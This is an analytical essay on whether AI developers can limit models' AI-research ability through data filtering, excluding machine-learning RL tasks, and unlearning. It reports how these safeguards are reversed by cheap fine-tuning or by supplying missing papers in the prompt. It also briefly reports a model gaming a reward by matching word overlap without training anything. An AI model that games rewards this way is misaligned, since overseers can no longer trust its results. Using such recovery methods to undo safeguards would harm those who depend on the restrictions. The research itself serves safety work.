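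The protein study gives some idea of how broad a filter has to be. Maiwald and colleagues' narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, and the broadest, which removed 42 times as many sequences, raised it by only 0.161. The loss on other proteins barely changed. Most of the damage was to one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best and which the narrowest filter already covered. A narrow filter for machine learning material could be similarly efficient if it removed the material from which models learn most, but nobody has established which material that is, and it could be ordinary tutorials as easily as research papers.

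### Training the ability back in

A model that has never learned a subject can still learn it later. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by fine-tuning its models on the biology papers that the test questions came from, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained clearly worse than the unfiltered model. The paper also tested models protected by circuit breaking, a treatment applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. Those models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the same training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

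The filtered models held out for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs only about $50 in rented computing time. They treat this as the cost of undoing the filter, which slightly understates it because the models had not fully recovered. The *Deep Ignorance* team expected data to be the greater obstacle, because the dataset and test questions they borrowed had cost their makers over $200,000. Machine learning has no such obstacle, because anyone can download the papers and much of the code for free.

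Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of a subject, to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to reverse as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as much, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, document filtering was far harder to reverse than circuit breaking. The studies used different unlearning methods and different measures of recovery, and the word list in *Deep Ignorance* may have removed the subject more thoroughly. Until somebody runs both comparisons on the same models, it would be unwise to assume that document filtering is much harder to reverse than unlearning.

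Recovery became more expensive as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models grew. They measured its cost in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of operations, for a model that had seen no viral proteins or close relatives:

| Parameters | Compute to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

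The dollar figures for the two smaller models are based on the study's price for the largest. Bigger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but this was outweighed by how much more they had to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Recovery still takes little compute compared with pretraining. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, and recovery needed at most about 0.4% of that. If the same share applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, restoring the missing subject would cost about $400,000. This extrapolates a long way from small protein models, but it suggests the rough scale. That amount would deter most hobbyists but would be a minor expense for an AI company.

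The two studies appear to disagree about how recovery changes with model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, whereas in the protein study the share of tokens needed rose with size. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to train on, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. The compute needed to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments could therefore have grown even as its share of pretraining compute fell.

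Rathi and Radford argue that because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, a developer could train one filtered model, release it to the public and then restore the missing content in a second version for trusted users, without starting again. They see this as an advantage. It is convenient for keeping AI research ability from outsiders, but it also means that a developer that had denied itself the ability could restore it with little extra training.

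The protein study also found that training on data the filter allowed can partly restore a withheld ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. The equivalent for AI research would be training on ordinary programming and data analysis, which every developer does extensively.

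### Supplying the knowledge in use

Filtering also does little to stop a model from using knowledge that a user puts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and a multiple-choice question about each, written by Claude. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so the paper recommends combining it with filtering. However, none of the paper's defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

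This test was easy for the models because Claude had instructions to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. The models only had to find an answer in a paragraph. Using a paper on a new optimizer to fix an unstable training run is much harder. However, an AI agent doing research normally has documentation, a code repository and a search engine available, and it can read hundreds of papers in the time a person takes to read one.

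Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work with Stephen Casper, now thinks the paper was too optimistic. He worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution for models with published weights, even though attackers can fine-tune those models or give them the missing documents. In 2025, he and his colleagues played down the danger from search tools because a person with the same tools could look up the answer without the model. By the autumn of 2026 he had changed his mind, because he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

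His example is machine learning research. A developer who filtered out the literature would be relying on the model's failure to learn from papers it reads on the job, but developers are working hard to make models better at this. Rathi and Radford raise the same worry about large models, which might learn a subject from a few examples in the prompt or from the few documents that a filter misses.

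They also point out that a model that lacks machine learning knowledge has to write out more of its reasoning. If it must look up how distributed training works and reason through it step by step, a classifier that monitors its written reasoning has much more to examine. Filtering can also make refusals easier to train. After Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline health questions, the model trained with token removal refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that controls the servers could use these effects to support its existing blocking methods.

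### What should carry over to machine learning

The practical side of filtering should carry over easily to machine learning. Screening text for machine learning costs about the same as screening it for biology, and there is no obvious reason for filtering early or by token to lose its advantage. The filter would almost certainly reduce a model's knowledge of facts that appear only in the specialist literature, such as the settings used to train a particular model or the known failures of a particular optimizer. These facts resemble the medical and biological facts in these studies. The weaknesses of filtering should also carry over.

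It is much less certain that the filter would reduce research ability. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers found that models filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output. AI research draws on precise knowledge, but it also includes debugging, planning experiments and noticing when a result looks wrong. These skills are not tendencies, but they also come from all over the corpus, including ordinary programming forums, where a model can learn to debug.

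A classifier that detects medical knowledge also catches much of the text that builds medical ability, judging by the size of the effect Rathi and Radford found. A classifier that detects knowledge about AI research is less likely to catch much of the text that builds research ability.

In the protein study, filtering lowered the larger models' scores more on tests of how mutations affect a virus's fitness than on tests of how they affect a protein's stability. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction transfer from non-viral proteins better than others do. Stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral proteins. By analogy, this weakly suggests that a filtered model might lose its knowledge of how large language models behave during training but keep most of its ability to make a training script run faster,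 since that is largely ordinary performance engineering.

The finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow is the least likely to carry over to machine learning material. Larger models in these studies fell further behind unfiltered ones because only the removed text could have taught them the subject. But larger models also get better at programming and mathematics, and if those abilities transfer to AI research, the gap could stop growing or even shrink. A model that reasons well enough might rediscover common techniques, especially if it can test its guesses on GPUs. This is the most important uncertainty about filtering, because developers would most want to restrict models far larger than any in these studies.

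There is also no good evidence that a model would keep its programming ability. The unchanged scores in these studies show that removing one subject can leave performance on distant subjects intact. But even Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly harmed performance on biology, and programming may well be closer to machine learning than biology is to medicine. O'Brien has expressed interest in a comparable case, removing knowledge of hacking while keeping ordinary software engineering. He thinks it may be difficult, though he says he once thought the same about biology. Success there would be better evidence about filtering out machine learning than another study of medicine would be.

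Chen and colleagues suggest removing only AI research papers that describe how a model might deceive or sabotage its developers. They aim to make models less able and less inclined to behave this way, so their filter would leave in the literature on training better models.

### A direct experiment

A direct test would train at least four models of the same size on the same number of tokens. One would train on unfiltered data, a second on data missing only research papers and large-scale training code, and a third on data also missing tutorials and ordinary uses of machine learning. The fourth, a control, would train on data missing an equal amount of randomly chosen programming and mathematics text, to show whether any harm came from losing machine learning material in particular or good technical text in general. All four would then go through identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

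The researchers would calculate the compute slowdown separately for machine learning papers, machine learning code, ordinary code and statistics. They would also test the models on practical research tasks, once from memory and once with documentation and a search tool. A large slowdown on papers with little change on practical tasks would mean that the filter had removed facts but left the skill. If performance on practical tasks and ordinary programming fell together, the two skills would be too closely linked for filtering to separate. Filtering would count as a success only if research performance fell while ordinary programming held steady, and most of the fall remained when the model could look things up.

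The main difficulty is model size. The unfiltered model must be good enough at research tasks for a loss to be visible. Rathi and Radford could not get a useful signal from medical exams with their smaller models, and Chen and colleagues had only 8.7 points in which a loss could appear. At the computing price in the protein study, training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $75,000, so four would cost about $300,000. A well-funded academic group could afford that, but a model of that size and training would probably manage only simple tasks, such as repairing a short training script. AI companies could run the experiment at a more useful scale, and repeating it at three or more sizes would show whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows or shrinks as models get larger.

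A smaller first experiment would withhold one technique instead of the whole field. Researchers could, for example, remove everything about training with low-precision numbers from the pretraining data, then ask the model to cut the memory use of a training run. If it reinvented the technique from its knowledge of computer arithmetic, filtering the rest of the field would look much less promising. They could then fine-tune one copy of the model on the withheld papers and another on ordinary code alone, to see how much of the ability comes back without machine learning text.

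## Leaving machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning

A model trained on filtered text still goes through reinforcement learning, where practice at machine learning tasks could teach it some of what the filter removed. Leaving those tasks out is the simplest of the three measures because it mostly means not building or buying certain environments. The evidence is also more direct than it was for filtering, because several groups have trained models on machine learning tasks and published the gains. Those gains give a rough idea of how much improvement a developer would give up.

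### From a task to a training environment

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an environment about damaged roads. The model receives a written task description, a Python interpreter and a set of artificial road images, blurred as if taken from a moving car. It must write a program that trains an image classifier and saves predictions for test images whose correct labels it can't see. There are only 147 images in total. The model can revise its program over up to 20 turns, and each run can take up to 90 seconds on one GPU. A separate script scores the final predictions.

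The environment then has to turn the score into a reward. Zhou and colleagues set thresholds for each task, modelled on the medals at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and gave partial credit for each one:

$$r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g$$

Here $f$ is the share of steps in which the model set out its reasoning in the required format, and $v$ is 1 if it submitted a valid prediction file. The other terms are each 1 if the score passed the threshold for the median competitor, bronze, silver and gold, respectively. On the road task, silver requires a score of 0.55 and gold 0.68, so a well-formatted attempt that scores 0.60 earns a reward of 0.9.

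This partial credit was essential. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the format and the gold threshold, their three models won medals in the same number of test competitions as before training. A developer who fails to remove a few badly scored machine learning tasks from training may therefore improve the model's machine learning ability only slightly.

Models can also earn rewards without doing any machine learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small model on past Kaggle competitions. In one competition, the task was to find the phrase in a tweet that best conveys its sentiment. Instead of training anything, the model wrote a program that searched each test tweet for the phrase with the highest score on a simple measure of word overlap.

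Run time causes another problem. Training usually involves many attempts at once, and the model learns from each as it finishes. Suppose the model chooses approach $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and a run takes $\Delta t_x$ seconds. In $T$ seconds, the training procedure collects about

$$n_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of that approach. A program that takes ten seconds affects the weights 30 times as often as one that takes five minutes, even if the model chooses both equally often. On one task, Yang and colleagues' model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. They corrected the bias by multiplying each update by the run time, so that $\Delta t_x$ cancels.

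Tian and Yang (2026) took the opposite approach in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reducing the model's reward the longer its program ran. Their reward is $r - \rho\delta$, where $\delta$ is the run time and $\rho$ is an estimate of the reward the model could get per unit of time if it used that time well. Under this rule, a program that crashed on its first line would lose almost no reward, so they treated every failed program as if it had run for the full time limit and added a penalty. The model then has to learn to judge whether an experiment is worth the computing time, which AI researchers do constantly and ordinary software tasks rarely require.

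### What the practice costs

The environment can score a software task in seconds by running unit tests, short programs that check whether the code the model changed behaves correctly. It can't score a machine learning task until the model's program has finished its training run.

Zhou and colleagues timed programs written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 60 past Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench collection, a run took 196.17 seconds on average. They traced the delay to the size of the datasets, which averaged about 4.09 million samples. They then had language models write 848 new training tasks in the style of the road task, with 50 to 200 samples each. The average run on these tasks took 14.31 seconds.

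Their settings allow a rough cost comparison. They updated the model 100 times. If each update covered 16 tasks, with four attempts at each task and up to 20 runs per attempt, training required up to

$$100 \times 16 \times 4 \times 20 = 128{,}000$$

runs. Zhou and colleagues give no exact figure for unit tests, so the last row below assumes five seconds.

| Task | Time per run | Total machine time | Waiting time with attempts in parallel |
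|---|---|---|---|
| Original competitions | 196.17 seconds | 6,975 GPU-hours | 4.5 days |
| Small artificial tasks | 14.31 seconds | 509 GPU-hours | 8 hours |
| Software with unit tests | 5 seconds | 178 hours, no GPU needed | 3 hours |

These totals are upper limits because some attempts end early. The totals also exclude the computation the model needs to write its programs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the original competitions would cost about $21,000 and the small tasks about $1,500.

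Tasks that resemble frontier AI research would cost far more. If each run trained a small language model for one hour on eight GPUs, the same 128,000 runs would take about a million GPU-hours, or $3 million, and the waiting time would be 83 days. A frontier developer could afford this, though it would probably make fewer attempts. It therefore has the strongest financial reason to leave out the tasks closest to its own research.

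If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone with a few thousand dollars could train the model on the kind of small tasks that the developer withheld. Leaving tasks out therefore offers very little tamper resistance, at least for skills that a dataset of 150 samples can teach. Such a dataset can't teach a model to keep a training run going across thousands of chips.

### How much models gained

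Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and trained it separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. Each training run took one to three days on eight GPUs. In an essay-scoring competition, the model scored 0.331 before this training, and the best of its 128 attempts afterwards scored 0.746. The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, in eight of the 12 competitions. However, they were tested only on the competitions they had trained on, so the experiment shows that a small model can become good at one problem but not that it becomes better at new ones.

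Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) did include new problems in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three text-classification competitions and held out three others, on toxic comments, the properties of materials and aerial photographs. The average score rose from 4.2% before training to 48.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 58.6% with their own method, Exploratory Iteration. It saves programs the model has already written and gives them back as new tasks to improve, favouring those where the model's results vary most, since these offer the most to learn.

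These figures are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues label them in one place as results on held-out tasks and elsewhere as averages over the practised and held-out competitions together. If they are averages, the gain on held-out competitions alone could be considerably smaller. Most of the gain also appeared in the model's first program, before any revisions. That program scored about 50% after training with the full method, compared with about 2% before. The 2% score suggests that most of the model's programs didn't work at all before training, and learning to write a working program is only a small part of research ability.

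Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks. Successful changes to a program earned a reward of

$$\frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}}$$

where $m_t$ is the score before the change, $m_{t+1}$ the score after it, $m_{\text{init}}$ the starting score and $m_{\text{best}}$ the best human score. An error earned −1. They report that the trained model outperformed DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 100 times as large, across three practised and ten new tasks. But they had first fine-tuned the model on transcripts of another model's work, so the result combines imitation with practice, and a comparison with a different model doesn't isolate the contribution of either.

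Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest estimate, because they tested the same models on 22 held-out competitions before and after practice. They also fine-tuned separate copies on transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through 60 competitions. The table shows how many test competitions each version won a medal in.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on transcripts | Trained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
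| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself won medals in seven competitions. Luck could easily explain a gain of one competition, but it is less likely to explain why all three models improved. Practice seems to have made these models moderately better at this kind of competition.

The experiment most relevant to frontier AI research is Tian and Yang's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to propose changes to the training program, while a separate frontier model wrote the code. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter model proposed a faster implementation of part of the optimizer and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. When the reward accounted for time, the loss fell below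 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both versions were trained on the task, however, so this figure measures the benefit of a better reward rather than of the training itself. Still, the trained model supplied ideas about what to try, which is close to what Fist and Khan call research taste.

These studies show little about how practice on machine learning tasks affected other skills, because they mainly tested machine learning. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and on using software tools, but separately, so their results don't show whether practice in one area helped or harmed another.

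### Whether software training teaches the same skill

The main objection to leaving these tasks out is that reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks may teach most of the same skill, since much of machine learning work is programming. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on software tasks alone and measuring its performance on machine learning tasks before and after. None of the studies discussed here did this, so the evidence is indirect.

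Part of the gain in these studies clearly comes from better general programming. Qwen3-30B-A3B submitted valid predictions in 15 of the 22 competitions before practice and in all 22 afterwards. It could probably have learned to format its files correctly just as well from software tasks. Yang and colleagues improved their best results by 22% when they gave partial credit for basic steps such as importing libraries and loading data, but by only about 4% when they corrected the bias toward fast programs.

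Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this explanation. After practice, it submitted valid predictions in one fewer competition than before but won medals in two more. The numbers are small, but they suggest that it learned something about building good predictive models, not only about submitting files.

Jiang and colleagues' starting model is also some evidence against the objection. Its developer, DeepSeek, had trained it to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, including on programming problems, but it scored only 4.2%. It also failed to learn one competition, predicting whether a request for free pizza would succeed, when it practised on that competition alone. It did learn when it practised on two other text competitions at the same time. Adding two software tasks instead would have been a good test of the objection.

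Transfer between different kinds of task is hard to predict. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games displayed as grids of text characters. The model scored 63.48% on reasoning problems it had not practised, better than versions trained on mathematics or code. If games can teach reasoning better than code does, code may not teach research well. But leaving out machine learning tasks may not prevent a model from gaining research ability either, since it could learn this from an unexpected part of the training mix.

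The missing experiment would need fairly little computation at small scale. Researchers could train copies of one model on software tasks, machine learning tasks, or an equal mixture, using the same amount of computation for each, then test them all on unseen competitions and on the NanoGPT speedrun. If the copy trained on software tasks gained nearly as much as the copy trained on machine learning tasks, leaving out the machine learning tasks would do little to limit AI research ability.

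### Whether research needs practice

The objection reflects a broader dispute about how people and machines become good at research. One view is that research is a craft, and that a model can only learn which results to trust and which experiments are worth running by running many of them. A unit test shows within seconds whether a program is right, but experimental results are noisy and slow, and a training run with a subtle mistake often still produces a reasonable-looking model. Zhou and colleagues take this view when they argue that copying expert transcripts doesn't teach the trial and error that models learn through practice. When they moved the transcript-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to an unfamiliar scaffold (the program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds results back to it), it submitted valid predictions in only 17.7% of a further 62 competitions, compared with 71.0% for the untrained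 model and 83.9% for the model trained by practice.

The other view is that a capable general model can work out what to do from what it has read, and can run experiments and learn from them during the job itself. Conitzer's example of a system that trained a language model from a single prompt fits this view. So do some of Zhou and colleagues' own results. Untrained Qwen3-14B won medals in four competitions with the scaffold they used for training and in six with a better one called AIDE. Practice added one medal in each case. In the further 62 competitions, which they scored by how the model ranked against human competitors, the choice of scaffold mattered even more:

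| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | Trained by practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler scaffold | 9.62 | 12.55 |
| AIDE | 37.73 | 37.86 |

Replacing the scaffold improved the score by about 28 points, while practice added almost nothing once the model had the better scaffold. Users can supply a scaffold at any time, just as they can give a filtered model the papers it is missing. These results are strong evidence against relying only on leaving machine learning tasks out of training, although practice did help the 30-billion-parameter model with either scaffold.

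Comparisons with frontier models don't show whether general ability makes practice on machine learning tasks unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than any of Zhou and colleagues' trained models with the scaffold used to train them, but outsiders don't know how many machine learning tasks Claude practised on during its own training.

It is also unclear whether practice matters less as models become more capable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the largest model gained the most, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it isn't just a stronger version of the other two. Kaggle competitions are also a limited guide, because they come with a fixed question, a dataset and a score, while a research scientist has to choose the question. If practice matters most for making that choice, these studies may underestimate what a developer could withhold. But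 my reading would overstate the measure's effect if a strong model can learn the same judgement from papers and its own experiments.

### Which tasks to leave out

The broadest rule excludes every environment in which the model trains, tunes or speeds up another model. The developer can enforce much of this rule by searching its environments for machine learning libraries and denying them access to GPUs. The rule would also remove practice at ordinary data science, which hospitals and shops pay for. Going by Zhou and colleagues' results, models of this size would win between one and three fewer medals in 22 competitions. Because this loss is small, the rule would do little harm to useful skills but would also do little to limit AI research ability.

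A narrower rule would exclude only tasks that involve language models, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and keep others, such as the road task. Customers would lose less, but both kinds of task share the same basic routine. Jiang and colleagues believe that their model's practice on text carried over to the held-out competitions, which included photographs and materials. If so, practice on photographs might carry over to language models, though none of these studies measured that.

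The developer could also exclude only long research projects. These are expensive to run, so it would lose few tasks it could afford to use. But Zhou and colleagues' models practised with runs of at most 90 seconds and then improved on full-sized competitions with runs of up to four hours. Short practice evidently helps with longer tasks, at least up to that length. A model trained on thousands of short tasks might therefore need little further practice to handle a project lasting several days, in which case the exclusion would achieve very little.

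Whichever rule the developer chooses, it also has to decide whether to train on its employees' research transcripts. When staff use a model to plan and run experiments, the transcripts record their decisions, corrections and abandoned ideas in more detail than any public document. A model fine-tuned on these transcripts could learn by imitation the skills it would have practised in the excluded environments. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning of Qwen3 models on Claude's transcripts, which gave the largest model two extra medals and the two smaller models none. Those transcripts came from a model working on Kaggle competitions, so they are a poor substitute for those of an expert research team. Still, it would make little sense to exclude machine learning tasks and then train on the transcripts of people doing the same work.

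Tasks written by models are harder to control because there can be so many of them and because their subjects can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues' system deliberately moves each task to a new subject, and the road task began as a competition about identifying animals in photographs. A filter based only on subject would classify it as road maintenance, so the developer would have to check what the program in each environment requires the model to do.

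*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) has one model write the environments that it then trains on. Starting from ten examples, the model writes small Python programs that generate reasoning problems and score the answers. The system accepts only programs that pass a series of checks and import only from an approved part of Python's standard library. This excludes the usual machine learning libraries, and a developer could adopt the same restriction as a simple safeguard. But the system also rewards the model for writing environments unlike those it already has, which could push it toward whatever subject the developer has left out.

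A more basic problem is that this method trains the model to design training material for a language model, which is itself AI research, even though no individual problem mentions machine learning. The model earns the most reward for creating environments that it can currently solve about 30% of the time, because those are hard enough to teach it something. Excluding this practice would mean giving up gains in reasoning. On a 4-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, the method raised the average score on reasoning tests from 72.4 to 74.8, while training on fixed public data or on hand-written environments lowered it.

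## Removing the knowledge after training, or confining it to separable parts

Filtering data and leaving out tasks can't help once a model has learned the machine learning literature, but the developer can still try to remove that knowledge through unlearning. A developer that plans ahead can instead train the model so that the knowledge collects in parts of the network that are easy to delete. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from work on biology knowledge, although one group tried to remove Python and another removed Lisp, a less common programming language.

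### The unlearning objective

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define unlearning by two requirements. The model should no longer show or retain the knowledge in the forget set, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same. A simple way to combine the two is to minimise

$$J(\theta) = L_r(\theta) - \lambda L_f(\theta)$$

where $L_r$ is the prediction loss on the retain set, $L_f$ the loss on the forget set, and $\lambda$ the weight given to forgetting. Plain gradient ascent uses only the second term.

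In this objective, $L_f$ has no upper limit. The loss on a token is 13.8 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, and 20.7 at one in a billion. Training can therefore keep lowering $J$ long after the model can no longer use the knowledge, and the extra changes damage other abilities. The MaxEnt method avoids this by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on forget-set text, which gives training a definite end point.

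### How RMU works

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, in 2024, and later studies often use it as a comparison. RMU acts on the model's activations instead of its predictions. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU picks one layer and trains the model with two loss terms. For a passage of $T$ tokens from the forget set, the forget term is

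$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x_t)$ is the activation for token $t$, $u$ is a direction chosen at random before training starts, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. For a passage from the retain set, the retain term is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_\theta(x_t) - h_0(x_t) \rVert^2$$

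where $h_0(x_t)$ is the activation in an untouched copy of the model. RMU minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

The forget term pulls the activations for all forget-set text toward the same meaningless point. A sentence about a virus and a sentence about a toxin then give the later layers almost identical input, so those layers can't produce the right continuation for either. The retain term keeps the activations for all other text where they were, so the later layers handle that text as before.

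RMU is probably so easy to undo because it changes weights in only a few layers. Whatever the later layers had learned about the subject is still there, and a little fine-tuning that repairs the activations can make it usable again.

RMU's forget and retain terms would also conflict directly on machine learning code. A script that fits a line to sales figures and a script that trains a language model may open with the same 20 lines of imports and file handling. Because a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, those lines produce the same activations in both scripts. If one script is in the forget set and the other is in the retain set, RMU has to both change those activations and preserve them. The developer could leave shared lines out of the forget set, but would then have to label code line by line.

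### Hiding knowledge and removing it

A model can stop showing knowledge that its weights still contain. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions about an invented Taiwanese author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. After unlearning with RMU, an 8-billion-parameter model answered a direct question about her father's profession with gibberish. When the question described her only as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books, the model replied that her father was a civil engineer. Across a set of such indirect questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7%.

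The paper's own method reduced leaks by 69.2% without changing the original weights. The model drafts an answer, a search finds the forbidden facts closest to the draft, and a small add-on rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. This only hides the knowledge, which stays in the weights. It could work well on a developer's own servers, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the add-on.

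Retraining a model on part of the forgotten material is a good way to tell whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Suppose a developer unlearns 100 unrelated facts, then fine-tunes the model on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. The 80 facts contain no information about the 20, so if the model now gets the 20 right, unlearning must have only hidden them. A 2024 study introduced this test and applied it to several unlearning methods, using facts that models had learned in pretraining. With every method, accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining was well over half what it had been before unlearning. Unlearning did seem to remove random birthdays that models had learned through fine-tuning, so knowledge acquired late may be easier to remove. Models learn most of what they know about machine learning in pretraining, so that knowledge may be harder to remove.

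The test is hard to apply to AI research because few of the facts are unrelated. A model that relearns how one optimizer works can guess much about another. A developer could test arbitrary details instead, such as the number of layers in particular published models, but this would show whether facts survived and reveal little about skill.

A simpler measure is how much retraining is needed to restore the whole subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. Their weak filter removed biology articles, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The last row shows their own method, which confines biology to a small part of the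 network. The final column compares the amount of biology text needed for recovery with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original corpus.

| Treatment | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Share of original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9.5% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Confined, then deleted | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

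Recovering from RMU took about a seventh of the work. The other three models had to be retrained on most of the subject, which is about as much as a developer can hope for. The absolute amounts depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons are safest within a single study. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical model, for example, recovered after only 0.10 million tokens.

### MUDMAN

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. In hundreds of small experiments, almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning usually brought it straight back down. Their method combines three techniques.

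Sondej and colleagues copy the model and train the copy, which they call the adversary, on the forget set. They then work out what changes would make the adversary unlearn the subject, and apply those changes to the main model. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant, that further training can't erase them while they are dormant, and that training the adversary on the forget set makes them active again.

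The technique that helped most was disruption masking. For each weight, let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on the retain set. The update uses

$$g = m\,g_u$$

where $m$ is 1 when the product $g_u g_r$ is positive and 0 when it is not. A weight therefore changes only if the change should help on the retain set as well. Other methods let unlearning damage the model and then try to repair it. The remaining technique rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink late in the process and slow it down.

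Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and report that it outperformed an earlier method called TAR by 40%. They left out TAR's opening step for the comparison, so the margin over the full version could be smaller. In the biology tests, they rejected any run that lowered the model's score on MMLU questions outside biology and health by more than one percentage point.

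One test of MUDMAN, an attempt to remove the ability to write Python, is closer to AI research than anything else in the unlearning literature covered here. It used Python functions with all the English comments removed as the data to unlearn, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. MUDMAN made Python harder to relearn than TAR did. This shows that unlearning can reduce a skill as well as a list of facts, at least when measured by how well the model predicts code. But Python and encyclopedia articles have little in common, and the retain set contained no other programming, so the test doesn't show whether the model would keep related skills.

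If the retain set were ordinary code and the forget set were machine learning code, disruption masking would probably allow far fewer weight changes. When a weight helps with both kinds of code, its unlearning and retain gradients have opposite signs, so the mask blocks the change. This protects programming ability but also preserves whatever part of research ability depends on the same weights, so the mask would make the conflict easier to see but wouldn't resolve it.

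Sondej and colleagues measured robustness only by fine-tuning, and they suggest the test with held-out facts as a next step. The result might be hard to interpret because MUDMAN is designed to resist fine-tuning. Accuracy on the held-out facts could stay low because the knowledge is gone, or because the knowledge remains but retraining failed to recover it.

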